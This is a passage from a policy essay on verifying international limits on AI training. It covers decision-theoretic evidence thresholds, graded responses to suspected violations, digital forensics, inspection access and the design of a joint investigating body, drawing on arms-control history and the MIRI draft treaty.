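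This is much better evidence than unnamed sources because anyone can download the weights and repeat the analysis. But DePue writes that the match "supports, without proving" that the companies also trained the models on Blackwells. Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, notes that it doesn't show where the chips were, who owned them or whether anyone broke the law. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) suggests that the companies may have used data centres abroad. The House Select Committee on the CCP had already found that Chinese companies use cloud services to get around chip controls.

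The fingerprint is much more likely to appear if DeepSeek used Blackwell chips than if it used older ones. But it would look the same whether DeepSeek had smuggled the chips into China or rented them in another country, so it doesn't help distinguish between those two explanations (the likelihood ratio is 1).

Other evidence may raise the starting odds of smuggling, though it doesn't show how DeepSeek got its chips. The Justice Department is investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company, diverted Nvidia chips, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026). *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) reports purchases by other Chinese buyers. Fifteen security and AI policy experts have asked the department to examine what Nvidia knew about smuggling, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *DOJ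 urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026).

DeepSeek very probably used Nvidia Blackwell chips to create at least one recent model, but as of early December 2026 the public evidence does not settle whether it smuggled them. A satellite picture of a large data centre in Inner Mongolia would not settle it either, since Epoch AI has identified one there that runs on Huawei chips. Diplomacy has also affected the US response. *DeepSeek was set to be added to US Entity List* (Morales, 2026) reported in June that the White House had held back a plan to put DeepSeek on its trade blacklist, to avoid raising tensions with China.

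## How much evidence should each response to a suspected AI violation require?

The evidence required should depend on how much harm a mistaken response would do. A private question does little harm to an innocent state, so a weak suspicion can justify asking it. A public accusation or a penalty needs much stronger evidence.

### The cost-based threshold

Decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, turns this idea into a rule. Let P be the probability that a state has broken the agreement. Let W be the cost of acting wrongly, meaning the harm of responding to a state that kept the rules. Let M be the cost of wrongly not acting, meaning the harm of holding back when the state broke them. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − P) × W, and holding back has an expected cost of P × M. Acting is better when:

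P > W / (W + M)

The legal scholar John Kaplan applied this formula to criminal trials in the 1960s, and MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan, "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process"* gives a short derivation. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%.

An inspection takes up staff time and may expose some secrets, but missing a large undeclared training run could be far worse. If the harm from acting against an innocent state (W) is 1 and the harm from failing to act on a real violation (M) is 20, inspectors should go in when the probability of a violation exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. A penalty does serious harm to an innocent state, so W is higher. If W and M are both 20, the threshold is 50%.

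In the earlier example of 200 data centres, two were in violation, and a flag raised the probability of a violation from 1% to 15%. That is enough for an inspection but not for a penalty. The total costs, in the same units, confirm this:

| Policy | Cost of acting wrongly | Cost of missed violations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Inspect flagged sites | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Inspect every site | 198 | 0 | 198 |
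| Penalise flagged sites | 198 | 4 | 202 |

The table assumes that an inspection always finds a violation in time to prevent the harm.

Critics object that Kaplan's formula counts only errors, although correct decisions also have value. Jellema (2025), in *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory*, reports that scholars who agree on the ten-to-one ratio set the standard of proof anywhere from 55% to 95% once they include the value of correct verdicts. O'Neill avoids this problem in arms control by assigning a value to all four outcomes. The simple formula gives the same answer as O'Neill's if W and M are differences. M, for example, would be how much better off the accuser is after acting against a real violator than after failing to act.

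The threshold for an AI penalty rises when the penalty would avert less harm. If a state has already trained a forbidden model and copied it, a penalty might avert only 5 of the 20 units of harm, so M is 5 and the threshold rises to 80%. M is also smaller if inspectors could settle the question within a week, because the choice is then between a penalty now and a penalty next week. If a week's delay would add 2 units of harm, the threshold is 91%. The 50% figure therefore applies only when a government has to choose between punishing at once and doing nothing.

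The formula also treats the other side's behaviour as fixed, but a state may behave better if it expects to be challenged. Weissenberger (1991), in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, considers an inspecting state that does not know whether its partner will always comply, always cheat, or comply only when the risk of being challenged is high enough. If the third type is likely enough, the inspecting state should choose the highest evidence threshold that still deters cheating. Otherwise it should base the threshold on costs and probabilities. A partner of the third type would cheat if the threshold were even slightly too high, so Weissenberger thinks a safety margin is natural.

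### Who would have to agree on the costs

The two governments would have to agree on W and M, and would need the support of their security agencies and probably their legislatures. Agreement may be difficult. Jellema describes a study that asked people whether it was worse to restrain a psychiatric patient unnecessarily or to fail to restrain one who needed it. The typical former patient thought one unnecessary restraint was as bad as 141 failures. The typical doctor thought one failure was as bad as seven unnecessary restraints. In the formula, these answers give thresholds of 99% and 13%. Legal scholars still disagree about the value of trial outcomes, according to *Re-thinking the criminal standard of proof*.

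States in a mutual agreement have one advantage over the patients and doctors. Each state would be both inspector and inspected, so a government that sets W too low exposes its own data centres to more intrusion. This advantage is weaker if one state has many more data centres or more valuable secrets than the others.

Jellema suggests choosing plausible costs, calculating the threshold they imply, and revising the costs if that threshold is unreasonable. Jellema's first attempt, for detaining a violent offender to prevent future crimes, gave a threshold of 10%. That seemed far too low, and revised costs gave about 50%. Negotiators could test their own costs on past cases, and should revise any that would have allowed a missile strike on Al-Shifa on the basis of one soil sample.

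Before anyone is under suspicion, the parties should agree on how much evidence each response requires. Once a government wants to punish a rival, its officials can weigh the harms of a false accusation and a missed violation in whatever way justifies doing so. Daley's reference agreement requires the parties to settle in advance what counts as a significant breach and what follows from one. Harack and colleagues add that states could finely adjust how certain they need to be, because they can make many of the checks more or less intensive.

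Fear can lead governments to overestimate the harm of a missed violation. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda with James McKeon, 2026) warns against building verification around worst cases, but accepts that governments find these hard to ignore when the stakes are high. American planners never stopped fearing a Soviet first strike, and the equivalent in AI is the fear that a rival will reach a crucial capability first. If a government assumes that any hidden training run would be catastrophic, it might set M at 2,000. With W at 20, the threshold for a penalty falls to 1%. That equals the base rate in the data centre example, so the government could justify punishing sites with almost no evidence against them.

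A better method is to average the losses a hidden run might cause. If there is a 1% chance of a loss of 2,000 and a 99% chance of a loss of 10, M is about 30 and the threshold is 40%. The government should also include the worst cases in W, since a false accusation could start the race the agreement was meant to prevent.

None of these harms can be measured precisely, so the thresholds are rough guides. *Arms Control as Uncertainty Management* (2019), a CISSM working paper, similarly recommends "judicious" use of decision theory in arms control.

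### A ladder of responses

Governments can choose among many responses, whereas a court has to convict or acquit. A ladder of responses would let governments gather evidence at the lower steps before deciding on the higher ones. The costs in this table are illustrative. M is low for the last two steps because inspections can continue while a government waits.

| Response | W | M | Probability needed | Likelihood ratio needed if the starting probability is 1% |
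|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private query | 0.5 | 20 | 2% | 2.5 |
| Inspection | 1 | 20 | 5% | 5 |
| Published finding | 20 | 2 | 91% | 990 |
| Suspension of duties | 100 | 5 | 95% | 1,980 |

The single flag in the data centre example has a likelihood ratio of 18, which is enough for a query or an inspection. Two independent flags have a combined ratio of 324, which is still well short of what a published finding requires.

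One unexplained anomaly, such as a power alarm that persists for a day or a batch of chips missing from an inventory, is enough to justify a **private query**. The query should identify what needs explaining, set a short deadline, and require the operator to keep all relevant records. Baker and colleagues also start with requests for clarification when evidence is ambiguous, and note that arms control scholars have found standing consultative commissions helpful for this.

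**Inspection.** To justify an inspection, inspectors need an anomaly that the operator's answer does not explain, or a flag strong enough that they should not wait for an answer, though a tip from an employee could also be enough. Baker and colleagues warn that rewards for whistleblowers may tempt employees to make false allegations, and suggest paying them only when other evidence confirms the claim.

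An inspection can start with what Baker and colleagues call a focused investigation, in which inspectors check more chips, jobs and staff at the suspicious site than they normally would. The extra checks also give operators a reason to keep good records. If doubts remain, the two sides can agree to more intrusive methods. A compliance test that normally reports only "yes" or "no" might reveal more detail. More people might see the files, starting with the operator's own employees and, in the most serious cases, ending with inspectors who read the code themselves.

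**A published finding** needs evidence that has passed the checks in the next part of this section. Investigators should also claim no more than the evidence supports. If they can prove only that an undeclared run took place, they should not allege concealment.

A mistaken finding can do harm well beyond the accused state. In October 2025, Asia Times reported, Daryl Kimball and Xiaodon Liang of the Arms Control Association said American claims that Russia and China had carried out very small nuclear tests were unsubstantiated. They warned that reckless accusations and talk of new tests could set off a chain reaction of testing. A false charge of secret AI training could similarly persuade other states to start training in secret.

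**Suspension of duties** means that the accuser stops keeping some of its own promises. It needs proof that the breach was significant under the agreement and that the other government was responsible. Baker and colleagues suggest a reporting duty to help establish responsibility. If a cloud company or host government should have noticed a violation but did not report it, its silence could be evidence that it was involved, though this evidence is weak if the violation was hard to notice.

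The accuser should first suspend duties that it can easily resume, such as sharing its chip records. Training a forbidden model of its own would do damage that it cannot undo if the accusation turns out to be false.

A cheater might try to avoid the more severe responses by committing many small, ambiguous violations. Suppose five sites each have a 15% chance of being in violation. If the cases are independent, there is a 56% chance that at least one site is in violation, but nobody knows which. That justifies inspecting all five more closely. Baker and colleagues also suggest deterring this strategy with partial penalties, or with penalties applied with some probability.

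A smaller penalty does not necessarily require less evidence. Cutting a fine by three-quarters may reduce W and M in the same proportion, which leaves the threshold unchanged. A partial penalty needs less evidence only if it reduces the harm to an innocent state by more than it reduces the deterrent effect. A payment that is refunded if inspectors clear the accused state might do this.

### Digital evidence

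Investigators could adapt most of the forensic rules for chemical samples to computer records. Digital evidence has one advantage over soil samples, because every copy of a file is identical and the accused state can analyse exactly what its accuser analysed.

The chain of custody for digital logs has to begin when the chips run the computation. Harack and colleagues propose network equipment that takes cryptographic fingerprints of the data passing through it and immediately sends them to inspectors. Two or three systems from different designers could record the same traffic and alert everyone if their fingerprints differed.

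Keeping the underlying data is harder, mainly because it may include medical records or classified intelligence. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing it would add only about 0.01% to the cost of running a model. They suggest, among other options, deleting the data after a few days if nothing looks wrong. But an investigator who asked for it two weeks later might find nothing and be unable to tell a routine deletion from a cover-up. A better rule would require the operator to stop deleting data as soon as inspectors notify it of an anomaly, and would treat any later deletion as a breach.

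Investigators should run known jobs as controls on the same kind of chip. These should include compliant jobs, which serve as blank samples, and training runs of the kind Kimpson suggested for testing power monitors.

The number of honest control runs limits how strong a finding can be. If a method raises no false flags in n control runs, investigators can be 95% confident that its false-flag rate is below about 3/n. A likelihood ratio of 990 requires a rate of about 0.1% or less, even if the method catches every violation. One method would therefore need about 3,000 control runs without a false flag. Two independent methods could reach the same combined ratio with about 95 such runs each.

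Organisers should regularly test the analysts by giving them recordings from honest and violating jobs without saying which is which. They should suspend analysts who report a violation in honest work, as the OPCW does with its laboratories. Daley would also have the parties agree beforehand on the kinds of cheating to test for, disclose who paid for the tests, publish confidence intervals, and have independent groups replicate the results.

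Two teams should check the evidence, each with software it wrote itself, and neither should see the other's conclusions until both have finished. If both teams ask the same AI model to interpret the logs, they may make the same errors. Harack and colleagues suggest using several neutral data centres in different countries for independent checks after a warning sign. At least one method should use evidence that the operator did not produce, such as readings from the inspectors' own power meter.

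**A written list of innocent explanations.** Before testing, investigators should list the innocent causes they can think of and the result that would support or rule out each one. They should publish the list with the finding, including any explanation they could not test. For a rerun that fails to match the declared result, the list could draw on the causes that Baker and colleagues identify:

| Innocent explanation | How to test it |
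|---|---|
| The model makes some random choices, and the operator did not save the number that determines them. | Check whether the declared answer is one that the declared model could plausibly give. |
| The model sends each request to one of several sub-networks, and the choice depended on other requests. | Rerun the whole batch, not just the one request. |
| The chips added numbers in a different order or rounded them differently. | Rerun the job on the same type of chip with the same software. |
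| A chip made an error. | Repeat the calculation on another chip, and check the first chip for faults. |

Investigators can sometimes estimate how much an innocent cause could explain. Baker and colleagues cite two studies of memory errors, one that found up to about one error per billion hours of a device's operation and another that found up to about thirty. At the higher rate, 100,000 chips would have about one error every two weeks. Random errors could then explain one mismatch but not a dozen on the same day. A single defective chip might cause a dozen, but they would all come from that chip.

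The list should also state which results would clear the site. American analysts had no such list for Iraq in 2002.

### If the training run finishes first

Careful investigation takes time, and a training run may finish before investigators have complete proof. Daley writes that a regime "provides information, not a warning" if it detects a run only after someone has trained and copied the model.

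The CWC's timetable would be too slow for AI training runs. Suppose a government asked for clarification on the first day of a 29-day run on 100,000 H100s. With ten days allowed for an answer and a wait of almost five days for access, the run could be half finished before an inspector saw the chips. A million H100s could finish the same run in three days, before the answer was due.

Publishing an accusation does not stop the run, so lowering the standard for a published finding would not solve this problem. It makes more sense to act quickly with reversible measures. Baker and colleagues suggest a precautionary pause in extreme cases, in which the operator turns off some or all of its chips while inspectors investigate. An innocent operator would lose time but not its work, because it can save a half-trained model and resume later. At the $2 an hour Baker and colleagues assume for an H100,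 pausing 100,000 of them would waste about $4.8 million a day. Pausing chips that serve customers would do more damage, so a pause should cover only the suspect chips.

Suppose that a mistaken pause does 2 units of harm, a completed violation does 20, and a real violation has an even chance of being completed before inspectors reach a conclusion. M is then 10, and the threshold for a pause is 17%. In the data centre example, one flag (15%) would fall just short, while two independent flags (77%) would easily justify a pause. If a site could complete a violation sooner, M would be higher and the threshold lower.

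Reversible measures such as a pause work well for declared data centres but poorly for hidden sites. A pause cannot stop chips that nobody has found, and a state that denies having a secret data centre will not agree to turn it off. Reversible measures also cannot recall a model that a state has finished and copied. In those cases, the agreement has to rely on the penalty for a proven violation to deter cheating, or on the other side's ability to catch up.

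### When refusal of access counts as evidence

A government that turns inspectors away may be hiding a violation, but it may also fear espionage. Daley points out that inspectors who measure a training run could learn how quickly a state can mobilise its chips, or which sites do national security work. A refusal is weaker evidence of a violation if honest states would often refuse too.

Suppose 80% of violators would refuse an inspection, and 40% of honest states would too because the inspectors could see everything. A refusal would then have a likelihood ratio of 2 and would raise a suspicion of 15% to only 27%. If managed access protected the site's secrets so well that only 5% of honest states refused, the ratio would be 16, and the same suspicion would rise to 74%. Better protection for secrets therefore makes a refusal stronger evidence of a violation, but 74% is still below the 91%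 needed for a published finding of secret training.

The agreement can also make refusal itself a violation. Panda notes that under nuclear safeguards, failing to submit to inspection counts as noncompliance. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could define refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation, and that the other parties could also presume that the refusing state had committed the underlying violation.

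Defining refusal of access as a procedural violation is easier to defend than presuming secret training. Proving the violation requires only a valid request and a missed deadline, as in Syria's case in 2020. Presuming secret training would risk falsely accusing a state that was only protecting its secrets, so the published finding should cover only the refusal.

The penalty for refusing an inspection still has to be substantial. If it were much smaller than the penalty for secret training, a guilty state would always refuse. To be fair to honest states, the penalty should apply only if the request followed the rules, the inspectors offered managed access, and the state failed to propose another way to settle the question. A long delay should count as a refusal if it gives the operator time to move chips or erase records.

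## Who could investigate AI violations without exposing secrets or serving one side?

No existing body could investigate AI violations without exposing secrets or serving one side. The best candidate is a technical secretariat that the rival governments run together, provided that neither can stop it from inspecting a suspected site. Inspectors would also need equipment that can check a data centre's work without revealing it, which nobody has finished building.

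### What inspectors learn besides compliance

A government that is keeping an agreement may still refuse inspections because they could expose other secrets. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is the main reason rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons. Inspections must be intrusive enough to make cheating unattractive, but they must not reveal so much that the inspecting side would rather use what it learns to attack or outbuild its rival than keep the agreement. If no level of access meets both conditions, no deal is possible, even if both sides would have been better off with one.

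In their model, a state that cheats pays a cost k and has a chance λ of finishing its weapon in each period. Finishing gains it G, compared with being caught and punished. The most its rival can offer for compliance is worth S, and τ is the chance that inspectors detect an unfinished project. Leaving out the discount on future gains, the state complies when:

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

The term in brackets is the chance of losing the reward, because everyone learns of a finished weapon at once, but only inspectors can discover an unfinished one. If λ is 10%, G is 6, k is 0.1 and S is 1, inspectors need at least a 44% chance of detection in each period. If the access needed for that would also show the rival where to strike, an honest state should refuse it.

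Coe and Vaynman's model assumes that inspectors sometimes miss cheating but never accuse an honest state. They note that a modest rate of false accusations would not change their results much, but that a higher rate would make a deal harder to sustain, because complying would no longer protect a state from punishment.

Iraq is one of Coe and Vaynman's main examples. The Special Security Office, which hid Iraq's weapons programmes, also guarded Saddam Hussein, so anyone who learned how it worked would learn how to reach him. The CIA had penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. American officials took Iraq's obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman think that if inspections had not endangered Saddam, Iraq would have accepted them in full and avoided the 2003 war. That may be too strong, since Iraq had spent years lying to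 inspectors to protect real weapons.

The United States and the Soviet Union avoided this problem in their 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles. American negotiators first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised they could not accept such inspections themselves. They later settled for access to a single production plant, with a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing technical details of the permitted ones.

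### Model weights and military work

An inspector could steal an AI model more easily than a missile, because anyone who copies the model's weights, the numbers set during training, has the model. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a memory card. To rerun part of a training run, inspectors need the weights from the start of that part, so one of the best tests of compliance requires using the operator's most valuable secret.

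Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that addresses part of this problem. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people. Their draft bars inspectors from taking storage devices or data out of a training site. But it lets the treaty's technical staff demand copies of a model during and after training, which creates a second place from which the model could be stolen.

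In military work, even summary reports can together give a rival useful information, according to Daley. A series of them may show when a laboratory runs its experiments, and patterns of chip outages may show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could also store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI. The MIRI draft requires governments to list the location of every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. It also authorises military strikes on AI hardware as a last resort, so the list could be used to choose targets. The list adds little risk for large sites, which satellites already show, but it matters for small or secret ones.

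In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) study how technology with both civilian and military uses complicates arms control. Daley uses their comparison between missile silos, which satellites can identify, and biotechnology, where a fermenter may be making beer, vaccine or a weapon. A large AI cluster is about as visible as a silo, but its purpose can be as hard to determine as a fermenter's.

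Scher and colleagues would allow lighter monitoring at sensitive military sites, to make the treaty easier to accept. A country that wanted to cheat would probably do so there. Coe and Vaynman defend a similar gap in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which covered civilian plants but not military bases, arguing that Iran might have rejected anything stricter. The gap is more serious for AI because a military data centre could carry out a forbidden training run by itself, whereas Iran would have needed uranium or plutonium for a bomb from large plants that inspectors were watching.

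### Equipment that both sides have vetted

Harack and colleagues assume that military and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that treaties may have to cover it anyway. They propose simple, single-purpose checking equipment inside data centres, together with a separate data centre that both governments have examined thoroughly. The operator would send an encrypted sample of its declared work to the separate centre, which would rerun it and report only whether the result matched.

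Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor attached to each AI chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. They think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. MIRI's *Summary* of that work adds that such a processor might be easier to make than an AI chip because it has less to do.

Equipment like this would remove the need for a foreign inspector to read the code or handle the weights. But it can only check the chips it is attached to, so it would not detect a hidden site. Both governments could also miss a flaw in a device, or one could find a flaw and keep it secret. When a rerun fails to match, people have to find out why, which may mean looking at the secrets after all.

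Daley proposes filterability, a requirement that the accused state can check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Technicians would test how much secret information leaks when inspectors ask many questions or combine the answers with other data. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow tasks, but Daley accepts that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile state. Daley also fears a cycle in which governments restrict access because they worry about spying, opponents of the agreement point to the resulting uncertainty, and demands for more access increase the worry about spying.

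Harack and colleagues expect rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain hard to verify even after five years of serious effort.

### Three possible bodies

| | Bilateral commission | Joint technical secretariat | UN-linked body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who collects evidence | Each government | Shared staff, using operators' records and managed access | International inspectors |
| Who judges it | Each government, for itself | A council of the rival governments | A board of member states |
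| Who can block an investigation | Either government | In the MIRI draft, the United States or China | The inspected state, by refusing entry |
| How states' intelligence comes in | Each side shares what it chooses | A special division receives it | States pass it to the inspectors, who compare it with their own findings |

A **bilateral commission** would be quick to set up, and few people would see the secrets. But it would have no neutral member to settle disputes, and either side could end it. Western and Russian visits to each other's biological sites broke down this way. Perkovich's *No Losers* discusses a more recent case, Russia's suspension of the transparency measures in New START, a treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons.

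A **UN-linked body** could more easily cover third countries, where a cheat might rent chips. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has expressed support for an AI counterpart to the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafted a treaty with elements of the CWC and the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. The IAEA has experience with intelligence from governments, including satellite images and documents about Iran's undeclared enrichment. Intelligence led it to demand a special inspection in North Korea in 1993, but North Korea refused. A UN-linked body would depend on the Security Council to impose penalties, and the United States and China both have a veto there. Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips, is not a UN member, though the IAEA inspects its nuclear sites under an agreement with Taiwan and the United States.

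Both Daley and the MIRI draft favor a **joint technical secretariat**. In the draft, a council that initially consists of the United States and China supervises the technical staff. A state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the council approves an inspection, the host must grant access within 24 hours. That is fast enough to catch some hidden runs, because 1,000 hidden H100s would take about 29 days to reach the draft's limit of 10^24 operations per training run.

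The council has to approve each inspection by consensus, however, so China and the United States could each block any inspection on their own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the CWC's challenge inspections, but the CWC gives the accused state no vote. A guilty state could also use its veto to escape any penalty for refusing inspectors access, because the inspection would never begin. Inspections should instead start automatically at a party's request, up to a yearly limit.

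The draft also handles intelligence badly, because it requires the secretariat to pass everything it receives to Washington and Beijing without filtering it. If an American agency reported a hidden site in China, Beijing would learn of the tip while it could still clear the site. The CIA feared this during the Yinhe affair, so agencies would probably keep their best information to themselves. The secretariat should be able to hold back a tip until inspectors have secured the site.

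The investigating body would also have to guard against false tips like those from Curveball, an Iraqi informant whom American analysts believed without being able to question him. Inspectors should use tips to decide where to look, but base findings only on what they confirm themselves. Some real violations would then go unproved, particularly if the operator emptied the site before they arrived, but the accused state could see and answer all the evidence behind a finding.

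A neutral country could also do the checking, and the Lowy Institute commentary proposes Australia. Coe and Vaynman think a third party works only if each side trusts it to report cheating and to keep the other side's spies out. China is unlikely to trust Australia, a close American ally, on either point.

### Safeguards and the failures they might have prevented

Vladimir Pasechnik defected and exposed the Soviet germ programme in 1989, 14 years after the BWC came into force. The MIRI draft is meant to encourage such people to come forward sooner. It bans retaliation against anyone who reports a violation in good faith, cancels confidentiality clauses that would silence them, and promises asylum to them and their families. Asylum could have helped Pasechnik's colleagues, but the ban on retaliation would have done little for them while they were still in Leningrad, because their own government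 would have had to enforce it.

Other parts of the draft would discourage whistleblowers. The draft protects their identities but also gives both governments everything the secretariat receives, so a Chinese engineer who wanted to report a hidden site could not be sure which rule the staff would follow. It also allows interviews with AI researchers, but lets the researcher's own government attend. Private interviews with a random sample of staff would be safer, because talking to an inspector would not suggest that someone was a whistleblower.

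The prospect of asylum can tempt people to invent stories, as it may have tempted some of the refugees who described yellow rain, so a whistleblower's account should count only as a tip. Whistleblower protection should also cover officials who dispute a false accusation. Wu Zhili, the Chinese army doctor who found no evidence of American germ warfare in 1952, had nobody to tell outside the accusing government.

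Managed access might have helped at Obolensk in 1991, when Soviet officials cited quarantine rules to keep visitors out of the plague laboratories, because the officials would have had to offer some other way of answering the visitors' questions. The MIRI draft also lets officials watch a suspected site and search vehicles leaving it during the 24 hours before inspectors enter, which would have made it harder for the Soviet hosts to clean up. A data centre operator can erase files without anything leaving the site, so managed access there needs records whose digital fingerprints the inspectors already hold.

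**Charging states for abusive requests** is meant to stop accusations like those Russia made about Ukrainian laboratories in 2022. It probably would not have stopped them, since a government at war would hardly notice the bill for an inspection. It could also deter honest accusers, who already had reason to fear that a search in Syria would find nothing. The MIRI draft's limit of 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country is a better idea, because each wasted request leaves fewer for real suspicions. Each accuser should have its own quota, or an ally of the accused state could use up the limit on harmless sites. Twenty visits are enough to follow up good tips but far too few for a random search.

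Published dissent could have shortened the dispute over the leaked Douma documents. For sensitive AI cases, Daley suggests a panel trusted by both sides that releases its conclusions and uncertainty ranges but protects its methods. That would not have settled the Douma dispute, which was about the method behind an engineer's calculation, so the panel should also publish the disputed calculation when this wouldn't expose a secret. Readers should give little weight to an expert who always sides with the government that appointed them, and much more to one who dissents from it.

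The yellow rain charge shows why an investigating body should have a duty to correct its findings. The American government repeated the accusation in 1987, the same year its own intelligence report undercut the medical evidence. Investigators would state in advance which results would overturn their finding, and would keep the data so that outsiders could retest it. If the finding was overturned, they would have to announce this as prominently as the original charge, and the parties would have to lift any penalties.

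The MIRI draft sets out what the council can do after finding a violation, but not how it would withdraw the finding. The council reviews military strikes and other emergency measures afterwards, but it decides by consensus, so a government that had bombed a data centre that had not broken the agreement could block a ruling against itself. An international body could publish evidence against a government's accusation, but could not force the government to retract it.

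### The sceptics' case

Sceptics point out that powerful states can ignore any of these bodies. Scher and colleagues themselves cite North Korea, which left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and kept building bombs despite UN sanctions. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, adds that Washington is reluctant to act on other states' violations because it wants to protect the arms control process (NIPP, 2026). The history of the 1987 missile treaty gives this some support, since the United States publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014 but did not withdraw until 2019.

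Enforcement matters less, though, when the main penalty for a violation is that the other side stops restraining itself. If inspectors establish that China has trained a forbidden model, the United States can resume its own training, and the Security Council cannot veto that response. China could do the same if the United States cheated. It is therefore important that the accused state cannot block the inspection, because its rival needs the facts to respond.

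That reply fails if a short lead in AI becomes permanent, which Daley assumes won't happen. In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspections were perfect and revealed nothing else, a deal would be possible however tempting it was to cheat, because the rival would learn of the cheating immediately and be no worse off than without a deal. Real inspections would be imperfect and would leak information, so this is only a partial answer.

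Scher and colleagues answer that nobody would win the race, because AI far beyond human ability would probably kill everyone, including the people who built it. They would also let any member attack a forbidden project if it had "credible evidence" and other measures had failed. Their case depends on how likely that catastrophe is. If a missed violation could end humanity, the cost-based rule from the previous section could justify bombing on a slight suspicion. But the next strike like the one on Al-Shifa might hit a data centre in a nuclear-armed state, and counting the risk of war would raise the evidence needed far above "credible".

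Governments could also abuse inspection powers. The draft would place American and Chinese auditors inside some companies and track where former AI researchers work, which could help a government recruit spies or control its own scientists. Scher and colleagues suggest limiting abuse with narrow powers and oversight by several countries, and argue that an unchecked race would concentrate power even more. That argument will persuade only people who share their view of where the race leads. The 1987 missile sensor is a better model because it gave inspectors very little they could misuse.

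A second NIPP (2026) paper calls it a "category error" to apply arms control's counting and capping to AI, which is a general-purpose technology and not a class of weapons. But the paper also says that the competition is over inputs such as computing power, chip factories and energy, all of which inspectors can count or measure. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that states can constrain the development of advanced AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Still, because AI is general-purpose, as NIPP points out, the checks would expose a lot of civilian and military work unrelated to any violation.

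Rivals have accepted intrusive checks before. In a recent book, Vaynman argues that states expecting deception sometimes risk an agreement anyway when domestic politics, such as a change of leader, makes the future uncertain. Such moments may be brief, so the technical work has to be done beforehand. Scientists from many countries spent two decades testing ways to detect nuclear explosions before governments agreed on the 1996 test ban treaty. Daley wants AI specialists to start similar tests now, in much shorter cycles, and Panda proposes an exchange between verification experts.
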